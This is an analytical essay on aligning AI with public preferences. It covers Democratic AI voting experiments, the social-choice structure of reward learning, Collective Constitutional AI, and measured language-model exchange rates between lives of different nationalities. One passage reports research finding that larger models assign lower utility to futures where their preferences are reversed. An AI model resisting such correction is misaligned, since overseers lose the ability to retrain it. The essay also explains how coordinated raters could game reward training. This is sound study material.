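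The learned rule is similar to the liberal egalitarian one but penalizes low contributions more harshly. It pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. In the example, Dan would get close to zero coins instead of 2.1, and the other three would divide the difference. A neural network computes the exact split, so the rule has no short formula. But the researchers had given the network no memory of earlier rounds, which let them chart what it would pay for any combination of contributions.

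### How people voted

In the main test, each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and then voted on which to use for a few more paid rounds. Players did not know that one of the referees was an AI, and they had to learn from experience how each worked. The AI's rule won 66.2% of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% of 740 against the libertarian rule and 54.5% of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule.

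The preprint by Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), breaks down the AI rule's vote share by how unequal the game was:

| Coins received by each of the three poorer players | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (most unequal) | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
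| 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| 10 (equal) | 71% | 60% | 65% |

The vote counts behind the last column add up to 1,768 rather than 1,744, which would lower the overall share slightly, to 53.8%. More importantly, the AI's rule lost the most unequal game to the rival it had trained against. The journal article pools the two most unequal versions and reports a combined share of 47.4%, with no reliable difference. That is fair, because four people who have just played together tend to vote alike, so their votes are not independent evidence. But simulated voters had given the AI's rule 51% in the most unequal game and 52% in the equal one, while real people gave it 65% in the equal game. The simulation was good enough to produce a popular rule, but it predicted its share of the vote poorly.

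The researchers also tested the system against human referees. They gave 61 former players up to an hour of training and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Among 244 new players, 62.4% of votes went to the AI's rule. The human referees were more reluctant than the AI to give the richest player a low payout, and they gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of what they had.

### A majority of sixty and a minority of forty

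A system that learns to win votes can learn to win them at somebody's expense. Take a country of 100 people who all receive 10 coins a round. Sixty live in cities and forty in the countryside. A rule moves money from the countryside to the cities, and its rival treats everyone alike. The simulated voters' formula gives these results:

| Gain for each city dweller over the game | Loss for each country dweller | Expected votes for the rule |
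|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 15 | 52 |
| 20 | 30 | 57 |
| 30 | 45 | 59 |

The rule's expected vote keeps rising with the size of the transfer. City dwellers become more likely to support the rule, while most of the country vote is already lost, so taking more from the countryside loses the system almost no further votes. If everyone always voted for the larger payout, the count would be 60 to 40 whether each country dweller lost 15 coins or 45. A similar problem arose in the LLM Economist, where two language-model workers kept outvoting a third.

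Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, traditionally called the "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in any realistic income distribution. The only minority in the game is a single rich player, and many people would accept some redistribution at that player's expense.

The AI's rule redistributed money at the richest player's expense, but only up to a point. A further experiment helps to explain why. The researchers trained a second system on simulated players who maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. In unequal games, its rule neglected the richest player and paid mainly the other three. When real people played under this rule, the richest soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and even the poorer players did worse. Of 736 people who tried both systems' rules, 57.2% preferred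 the original. Koster and colleagues conclude that people do not want a policy that serves only the interests of a poorer majority.

The result is less reassuring for minorities in general. In the most unequal game, the richest player receives 10 of the group's 16 coins and can refuse to contribute any of them. The other players need those coins, so a rule that neglects the richest player loses votes. A poor minority would have much less to withhold, and a real government can tax people who would rather not pay.

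Koster and colleagues suggest adding protection for minorities to the system's objective, much as laws protect them against elected majorities. This could work, but someone would have to decide which groups to protect and how much weight to give their losses, which is the kind of decision the researchers meant to avoid by using votes.

### Whose votes, and on which options

The researchers made several other choices that voting could not settle. A vote share has meaning only against particular rivals, which the researchers selected. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues treat this as a safeguard, since people keep some control over the system by specifying what it competes against. It also gives considerable power to whoever draws up the list. The researchers checked for cycles like the one among the trade ministry's three policies and found none. But they used simulated voters and checked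 only one family of rules, which had two adjustable settings, while a national budget has many more dimensions.

The electorate consisted of people in Britain and the United States who do small paid tasks online. The researchers recorded no personal information, so it is unknown how closely these players resembled either country's public. Everyone affected by the rule could vote on it, whereas a country's policies also affect people who cannot vote, such as foreign residents and future generations. The game also assigned wealth at random, and taxpayers who believe they earned their money may be less willing to see it shared out according to means.

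In some ways, the vote was better than a real referendum. People had tried both rules before choosing, and the choice affected their pay, although the whole session paid no more than £8. The vote also gave minorities more influence than majority rule would. Each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so a lone dissenter had a one in four chance of getting their way. This weighted lottery removed any reason to vote tactically, though few countries would choose a tax system that way.

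*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, 2022) objects to calling any of this democratic. It describes the method as experimental economics coupled with machine learning, and argues that democracy also requires political leadership, organised groups and public deliberation. The point about deliberation is the most damaging, because people who argue about a policy may change their minds, and a system that adds up existing preferences cannot take that into account. In the game, players chose between two referees supplied by somebody else and could not propose a third. The complaint about leadership is weaker, because Koster and colleagues explicitly reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide whether to adopt anything the method produces.

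Oliver Hauser, who co-wrote the study, said in a news release from the University of Exeter (2022) that learning to maximise votes "ensures that humans remain 'in the loop'". People supplied the training data and judged the final results, but the votes used during training came from simulated people who followed a one-line formula. The experiment is good evidence that the method can find a rule that most people in a small group prefer to some well-known alternatives. A government could use the method to generate proposals. Aligning a system with a public would take much more, because the public would need a say over the options and those who lose the vote would need some protection.

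### A planner that maximised total return

Several of the same researchers later dropped votes from the objective. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximise the total amount players took home from a shared pool.

The pool starts with 200 units. In each round the planner offers some of it to each of four players, who keep part of their offer and return the rest. Returns grow by 40%, but the pool holds at most 200 units, and the game ends if it is empty. When the planner made equal offers, players could rely on what others returned, and only 5% of groups kept the pool going for all 40 rounds. When the planner made offers proportional to what each player had last returned, 60% of pools survived, but never with all four players still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing was offered nothing in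 the next round, and so had nothing to return from then on.

The AI planner avoided both outcomes more often. When players returned too little, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then drew them back with a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full. Players earned about 150% more in total than under proportional offers, and their earnings were more equal.

The planner's policy was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple rule to imitate it. The rule blends equal and proportional offers, and the weight on equal offers is

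w = (R / 200)^22

where R is the current size of the pool. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same. At 190 units only about a third of the money goes out in equal shares, and at 180 about a tenth. In practice the rule favours those who give back until the pool is nearly full, and then includes everybody again.

In a comparison with 80 groups under each system, players earned more in total under a retrained version of the AI planner but were more equal under the simple rule. They clearly preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more eager to play under it again.

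It is not clear why players preferred the simple rule. The researchers had explained in plain words how it worked, but told those under the AI planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, a deliberately vague message. Players may have liked the rule itself, its more equal results or simply the fact that someone had explained it to them, and the study can't separate these reasons. Players also never chose between the two. They rated only the "manager" they had just played with, by agreeing or disagreeing with eight statements on a five-point scale (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2024 preprint). If those ratings predict how people would vote, the AI planner would have lost to the simple rule even though it earned players the most money.

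## Principles written by the public: Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a language model. This gave the public a larger role than in DeepMind's investment game, where players voted on rules that somebody else had designed. The researchers wanted an alternative to the usual training method, which also draws on many people's opinions but combines them by a rule that developers rarely state.

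### What training does with disagreement

In learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices and fits a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a single score. The usual method assumes that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r(a) and r(b) are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that a wins about 88% of the time. The developer finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers.

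The formula doesn't identify the rater, so if a pensioner and a soldier disagree about an answer on defence spending, the method treats their disagreement as random error around one shared opinion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that influences raters but never reaches the reward model "hidden context". It proves that when raters differ in such ways, the fitted scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter awards points by rank. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that some reward models with less freedom to set scores will, in certain cases, score an answer below one that every rater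 likes less.

The Borda result follows from how the scores are fitted. If an answer won more comparisons than its score predicted, raising the score would improve the fit. So at the best fit, every answer's predicted wins match its actual wins, and its rank depends on its total wins, regardless of which answers it beat or who voted for it.

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers x, y, z and the other 45% rank them y, z, x. A first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none:

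| Answer | Points from the 55% | Points from the 45% | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.55 × 2 | 0.45 × 0 | 1.10 |
| y | 0.55 × 1 | 0.45 × 2 | 1.45 |
| z | 0.55 × 0 | 0.45 × 1 | 0.45 |

A majority of raters prefer x to y, but training favours y. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.53 for y, 0 for x and −0.99 for z, which imply that 63% of raters prefer y to x, when only 45% do.

The case for y is that every rater ranks it first or second, whereas 45% rank x last. For a public information service, which must also serve the losing side, y looks fairer. The case for x is strongest when the majority has a right to decide, as in a referendum between x and y, and nobody seriously proposed z. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and repeat the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that attract both strong support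 and strong opposition.

The result also depends on z being on the list. If the developer had shown raters only x and y, x would have won by 55 to 45. This violates independence, one of Arrow's four conditions. With z still on the list, adding a paraphrase of x that every rater finds slightly worse than the original puts x ahead of y, 2.10 to 1.90. Language models can cause this by accident. Halpern and colleagues warn that a model produces many near-copies of its most likely answers, so the winner can depend on how many versions of each answer happen to be in the sample.

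An ordinary data-cleaning step can also reverse the result. Before training, many developers replace the raters' split votes on each pair with the majority's verdict. This produces the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins, and x wins both of its contests. An and Du (2026) say in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that such training commits developers to a voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

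Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 55% pretend to like y least, y's score falls to 0.90, z's rises to 1.00, and x wins with 1.10. A political party or a foreign state would have good reason to organise raters to do this to a government's system.

The Borda count also doesn't take into account how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college. The researchers proved that no method using only comparisons can always identify the answer with the highest average benefit.

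They propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, which would show developers where raters disagree. They tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

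### Recruiting the public

Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, puts some of these value judgments in writing. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model, instead of a human rater, judges which of two answers better fits a principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees an advantage in principles that the public can read and debate, in contrast to "opaque choices by crowdworkers". But a small team at the company still wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the public wrote the principles instead.

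A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the researchers depended on the company's demographic categories. They also admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. They argue that the filter did little harm, citing a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But far more people are likely to have heard of ChatGPT than to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it, so the filter may have excluded well over half the public. A government could hardly exclude people who take no interest in AI, because they still pay taxes and claim benefits.

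Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Seven came from Anthropic's existing constitution, and several were deliberately contentious. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

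The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. The average participant voted on fewer than 40 of these. Participants could not discuss the statements with one another, and Huang and colleagues list this as something to improve.

The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because their chatbot had no means of reporting anything. That removal would be hard to defend for a government system that can see tax returns or police files, because whether it should report illegal activity would be one of the most important questions to ask.

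### Agreement across groups

The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. They sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their voting patterns, then gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The published group sizes are 708 and 386, which add up to 92 more people than the study reports recruiting. The discrepancy makes little difference to how the score works, as three invented statements show:

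| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | Dropped |
| 99% | 40% | 78% | 0.40 | Dropped |

The first two statements are equally popular overall, but only the first gets in. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority". The score partly answers that concern, because a large majority in one group can't outvote the other. But it protects only minorities that vote alike on many statements, so it wouldn't protect people with a rare illness who are scattered across both groups.

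The cut-off was 0.723, or about 85% agreement in each group. The researchers set it by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. This kept the two constitutions comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail. The cut-off is not based on any theory of how much agreement a rule needs, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have chosen a different one.

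The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements missed the cut-off. The method is designed to drop statements that divide the groups. If most of one group put the common good first and most of the other put individual liberty first, both statements would fail and the constitution would take no position. The same would happen if the groups split on whether the AI should prioritise marginalised communities, correct historical injustices or protect offensive speech. When these questions come up, the rest of the model's training will determine how it answers them. That may be tolerable in a chatbot, but a system that divides a national budget has to take a position on some of these questions every year.

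Huang and colleagues found little polarisation overall and suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". The statements themselves may explain much of the agreement. Almost anyone can accept that an AI should be kind or tell the truth, and participants never saw examples of how a model would act on such a principle.

### How the public's model compared

The researchers merged statements that made the same point so that no idea would be counted more than once. They then rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the finished constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, on presenting all sides of an issue and on serving people with disabilities. Its principles described behaviour to aim for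 more often than Anthropic's, which concentrated on behaviour to avoid.

The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the settings and the random seeds, so any difference between the models should come from the principles. The public's model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and language and 85.6% on school mathematics, while the standard model scored 72.4% and 85.2%. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias than the standard model in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

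Human raters who talked to both models found them about equally helpful. The models' harm ratings differed by a barely significant 22 points on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess), which means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper's text describes this as a small advantage for the standard model in harmlessness, but the results table labels the same figures "harmfulness", which would give the advantage to the other model.

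For a government, the most interesting result is that the public's model matched Americans' political opinions less closely than the standard model did, by two to three percentage points, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's principles on impartiality. It was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When they asked whether the moon landing had been faked, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the standard model refused to answer. These Americans apparently wanted an AI that informs them without taking sides, rather than one that shares their views. A developer who measured alignment by comparing a model's opinions with opinion polls would have concluded that the public's constitution made the model worse.

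The experiment did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow any particular principle. There is fairly good evidence that the public changed the model's behaviour, but much less that the model does what the public asked.

### When approved principles conflict

Participants voted on each statement separately, and separate votes can produce contradictory rules even when every voter is consistent. For example, three citizens might vote on a national budget. The government can't borrow, so it can avoid raising taxes, increase defence spending or keep its other spending at the present level, but it can't do all three.

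| Citizen | Hold taxes | Raise defence spending | Keep other spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boris | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Ana would pay for more defence by cutting other spending, Chloe would pay for it by raising taxes, and Boris would leave defence, other spending and taxes as they are. Each of their budgets balances. But two of the three want more defence spending, two oppose cuts elsewhere and two oppose higher taxes, and a budget that follows all three majorities does not balance. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. An AI system given these three majority-approved principles would have to break one of them, and the votes don't determine which.

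A higher threshold helps prevent contradictions. Anyone with consistent views must reject at least one of three incompatible items, so average support for the three cannot exceed two thirds. With seven items that conflict only when all are taken together, average support can reach six sevenths, or 86%. If all participants had voted consistently, a cut-off of about 85% in each group would have kept out any contradiction among six or fewer principles, but a larger set could still conflict. If Ana, Boris and Chloe each spoke for a separate opinion group, all three items would have a cross-group score of zero, and the constitution would be consistent because it would contain nothing about the budget.

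In practice, principles conflict mostly because people accept both without having to choose between them. Almost everyone wants an AI to be both honest and kind, but the two can require different answers to a grieving widow. Huang and colleagues concede that they did not address such trade-offs and left them to the model. The standard method judges each pair of responses by a principle drawn at random from the list, and the reward model doesn't receive that principle as input, so the principle is also a hidden context. If the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues applies here, training settles conflicts between principles by something like a Borda count in which each principle has one vote. A principle against causing deaths would then carry the same weight as one favouring concise answers.

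### Other ways to combine preferences

Recent research on social choice, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers several alternatives. One is the *maximal lottery*, which picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that, on average, no other answer or mixture of answers would have a majority over it. An answer that beats every rival head to head, like x in the first example, gets all the probability. Each of the trade ministry's three policies beats one rival and loses to the other, and each gets one third. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards this target by having it compete against versions of itself, without first scoring each answer.

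Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee among rules that use one anonymous comparison per rater. Let η measure how closely raters' choices follow their real preferences. When η is large, the best available policy can give people up to about η/2 times the average benefit that Nash learning delivers. For ordinary reward learning, the worst case is at least about η, or twice as bad. Neither guarantee is strong, mainly because one comparison reveals so little about a person. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater provide enough information to optimise for any welfare formula the designer chooses, including those that protect people who would otherwise do badly.

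*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares several more rules. A *random dictatorship* answers each question as one randomly chosen person would. Like the weighted lottery in DeepMind's game, it gives nobody a reason to lie, but it ignores the strength of people's preferences and in the worst case can lose nearly all the available welfare. Under a *harm floor*, the system seeks the highest average welfare that leaves nobody below a set level. In effect, this gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below that level.

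The rules give different results for the same raters. Suppose the 55% value x, y and z at 10, 3 and 0, and the 45% value them at 0, 6 and 4:

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Borda count, as in ordinary reward learning | y |
| Copeland rule, after majority labelling | x |
| Maximal lottery | x |
| Random dictatorship | x 55% of the time, y 45% |
| Highest average welfare | x |
| Highest average welfare, with nobody below 3 | x half the time, y half the time |

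Three of these rules choose x every time, which leaves 45% of people with their worst answer. The harm floor prevents this but lowers average welfare from 5.5 to about 4.9. Answering at random suits a chatbot, which may get the same question thousands of times and can give each side its share of the answers, but a ministry can't do this with a treaty it signs only once.

More favorably for ordinary training, Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that if raters choose consistently and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, it has the same effect on people's welfare as a model that answers each question as a random rater would. Raters then have nothing to gain by lying. This differs from the Borda result, in which the 55% gained by pretending to like y least, because it assumes that the model varies its answers in line with the scores. If a developer pushes the model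 to give only the top-scoring answer, it gives the Borda winner, and raters again have an incentive to lie.

They tested the rules on real choices that people had made about four subjects: who should receive a donated kidney, where to send surplus food, whom a self-driving car should spare and which chatbot answers are better. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. They estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, then calculated how much the person would gain or lose under each rule compared with a system that picked at random. In the chatbot data, ordinary training, random dictatorship and even the rule that maximised average welfare each left some people worse off than random picking did. Harm floors kept everyone above the chosen level but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more. A small number of people accounted for that loss, because satisfying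 their preferences left everyone else worse off.

People mostly wanted the same things on kidneys and food, differing over how much each mattered, but they often wanted opposite things on chatbots and car accidents. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of welfare in all four datasets, far less than in its theoretical worst case. These results are calculated from estimated preferences, which the researchers reduced to 15 features in the chatbot data, and nobody has lived under the resulting systems. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights and the floors, which they call a governance question.

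### A sample without a mandate

In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it intends those models to behave. OpenAI reported that participants largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, it made some changes, and it decided which ones to adopt.

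Both exercises face the objection that nobody elected the participants. An American who dislikes the public constitution can't vote out the 1,002 people behind it or the researchers who chose the opening statements and the cut-off. Huang and colleagues say they avoid strong claims that their participants represent the will of the American public. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, take the objection further. They want the public to have a say at every stage of development, including whether to build the system at all, what its goal should be and what data to train it on. Participants in the Anthropic experiment could propose rules for a chatbot, but they had no vote on whether to build it.

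The participants were not elected, but neither were the developers or the paid raters whose choices developers would otherwise use. Many countries also let unelected jurors decide whether a person goes to prison. A sample that roughly matches the population represents the public better than a few employees in San Francisco, and every participant had the same chance to propose principles and vote on them. This satisfies much of what Gabriel asks of a fair process for choosing principles.

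The jury comparison is limited because jurors get their authority from a law, which an elected parliament can change. The reply therefore justifies letting a sample of the public advise on a government's AI, but not letting that sample bind everyone else. If a parliament debated the public's draft and passed it as a statute, voters would know whom to blame. Members of parliament could also settle the questions that the cross-group score left out, and amend the text when the system behaved badly.

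Sampling does have one advantage over elections, which is that it can include people who aren't allowed to vote. A sample drawn from all of a mill town's adult residents could include a weaver who is left off the electoral roll because she isn't a citizen. This matters if, as Konya, Turan and colleagues suggest in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), a system serving a local government should follow the will of the people it affects, whoever they are.

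## How language models weigh lives of different nationalities

The tax planners and the investment game each dealt with one closed group, so neither had to compare citizens with foreigners. But government decisions about vaccines, refugees and wars affect people abroad. If a ministry consults a language model without telling it how much a foreign life counts, its advice will still imply some weight. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such weights. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

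### From forced choices to an exchange rate

The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. A model with no clear preference often picks the same letter every time, and swapping the order splits those answers evenly between the two outcomes.

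They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Each utility has an average, μ, and a spread, σ, and the predicted probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. Equal averages give 50%. If the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. When the fitted utilities correctly predict choices that the researchers held back, the model's answers behave as if they came from a single ranking.

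To compare nationalities, the researchers varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that gives the same utility as one life in another. Suppose the utility of saving N lives is a × ln(N) + b, where a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan than for the United States. One Japanese life then equals N American lives when 0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15, so N is about 10. Because of the logarithm, a small error in the gap between the two b values changes the rate substantially. If the true gap were 0.2 smaller or larger, the rate would be about 7 or 15. Saving 1,000 people instead of 100 also adds only as much utility as saving 10 instead of 1, so a health ministry that used this formula to plan would neglect large disasters.

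The blogger Arctotherium, in *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, summarised GPT-4o's full ranking, from most to least valued, as Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. Nigerians were valued about 20 times as much as Americans. Mazeika and colleagues note that when someone asks the same model directly, its answer may be that it has no such preference. A ministry that relied on such answers could therefore miss the ranking.

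### Larger models give more consistent answers

The main experiments covered 23 models, 18 of them open-source. The researchers compared the models' capability using scores on a general knowledge test. More capable models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles like the trade ministry's. In the largest models, the chance that three random outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. Fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better. Larger models had utilities more similar to one another's, probably because developers train them on overlapping data.

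A model may answer A-or-B questions consistently without acting on those answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The utilities predicted 93% of held-back choices about countries, but the paper describes a gap between such utilities and the models' behaviour.

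Because the question mentions an "implied state of the world," a model might also interpret the rescue of ten Nigerians as evidence about conditions in Nigeria, perhaps that its hospitals have improved. Its answer would then reveal little about how it would divide a limited supply of medicine.

Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which bears on who could correct such a system. Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that present models resist retraining, and the remedy they propose relies on retraining.

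### An assembly of simulated citizens

Mazeika and colleagues proposed replacing a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, in which a random sample of the public hears evidence, discusses a question and makes recommendations. They tested the idea with simulated citizens.

The researchers drew profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large census survey, listing each person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. For every question, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, played six of these people and cast a vote for each. The researchers then trained a smaller Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the split of votes on 10,196 questions. This training raised the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of the test questions. The researchers also report less political bias.

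These figures show that retraining can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target. No real person voted, so that target may not have matched the American public's preferences. In effect, a small model learned to copy a larger model's simulation of Americans. The simulated citizens also never heard evidence or argued with one another, which are the main differences between an assembly and an opinion poll.

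Several of the researchers' choices shaped the votes. They assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans with equal odds, so a rancher in Wyoming was as likely to be a Democrat as a Republican, and nobody was an independent. They also told the model not to give Democrats far-left views or Republicans moderate ones. They may have been trying to offset the model's own leanings, but the fall in political bias partly reflects these instructions.

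A panel of six is also too small to give a reliable verdict on any single question. If 60% of the public prefers x to y, a majority of six random citizens will favor x only 54% of the time. They will tie 28% of the time, and a majority will favor y 18% of the time. Training on thousands of questions, each with a new panel, averages out much of this noise.

The researchers measured the retrained model's political preferences but did not report new exchange rates between nationalities, so it is unclear whether retraining fixed the unequal valuation of lives. Every member of the simulated assembly was American, so even a perfect simulation would teach the model how Americans value Nigerians without giving Nigerians a say.

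### Whether simulated citizens can replace real ones

Anthropic's public constitution drew on about 1,000 people, and recruiting them was expensive enough to make simulating the public tempting. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine open models could play the people of 59 countries. It compared the models' answers to 160 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with those of real respondents of similar age, gender, education or income. Average scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.74, where 1 means that the predicted spread of answers matches the real one exactly.

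The models were most accurate for North America, Europe and Australia and least accurate for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income per head, internet use and quality of government. More than 95% of Iraqis said that they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans, but the model with the best average accuracy predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of all the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis, so an Iraqi ministry that consulted them would get a picture of public opinion skewed toward American views.

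Changing the language of the question can make a model's answers more accurate. When the researchers asked in English whether Jordanians would choose freedom or security, Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model, put 100% on freedom, though 90% of real Jordanians chose security. When they asked in Arabic, it put 79% on security. However, Arabic made two of the Llama models less accurate. Giving a model real survey answers to three related questions worked more reliably, improving both average accuracy and the balance between countries for nearly every model. But this requires a recent survey of the real population, and simulation is supposed to avoid that expense.

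Simulated citizens of different countries are also too alike. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared life satisfaction across countries after adjusting for income, health and similar factors. The remaining differences ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points in real data, but mostly from −0.5 to +0.5 in the models' predictions. Mexicans reported unusually high satisfaction, which the models did not predict. A planner that took its citizens' utilities from such a model would have the wrong figures, whatever welfare formula it used.

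A similar bias affects the advice that newer commercial models give. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on behalf of users in ten countries. On a five-point scale from group duty to individual choice, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers, and 1.85 points more in Nigeria. The exception was Japan, where the models treated users as more group-minded than surveys suggest. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the two other language models that scored the advice agreed only moderately, and because the survey questions matched the dilemmas loosely. For example, attitudes to divorce stood in for attitudes to arranged marriage.

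### Preferences that change with the task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) challenged the idea that a model has one set of exchange rates. They gave five models choices between 50 outcomes, sometimes as a bare question and sometimes while the model was writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The outcomes included averting one death in each of seven world regions.

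The overall rankings hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But within the category of human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged only 0.71, and for one model it fell to 0.42. The models consistently ranked saving a life above receiving money, but were much less consistent about whose life to save. Rewording a question or changing the randomness of the model's answers had far less effect, at least in a related test on ranking countries.

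Exchange rates also changed between contexts, by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. We can't apply this figure directly to GPT-4o's ten-for-one rate, because Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o and defined the rate differently. They divided one outcome's utility by another's, whereas Mazeika and colleagues asked how many lives on one side balance one life on the other. But the result is a good reason not to treat any such rate as a fixed property of a model.

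Relative to their own averages, all five models in the test on countries shifted towards richer countries when asked a question without context and towards poorer ones when writing a video script. This suggests that asking without context produces its own slant, though earlier researchers had treated it as neutral. The test covered judgments such as which country has "better vibes", so it is only weak evidence of how models weigh lives. None of the contexts resembled advising a minister, which a government would need to test.

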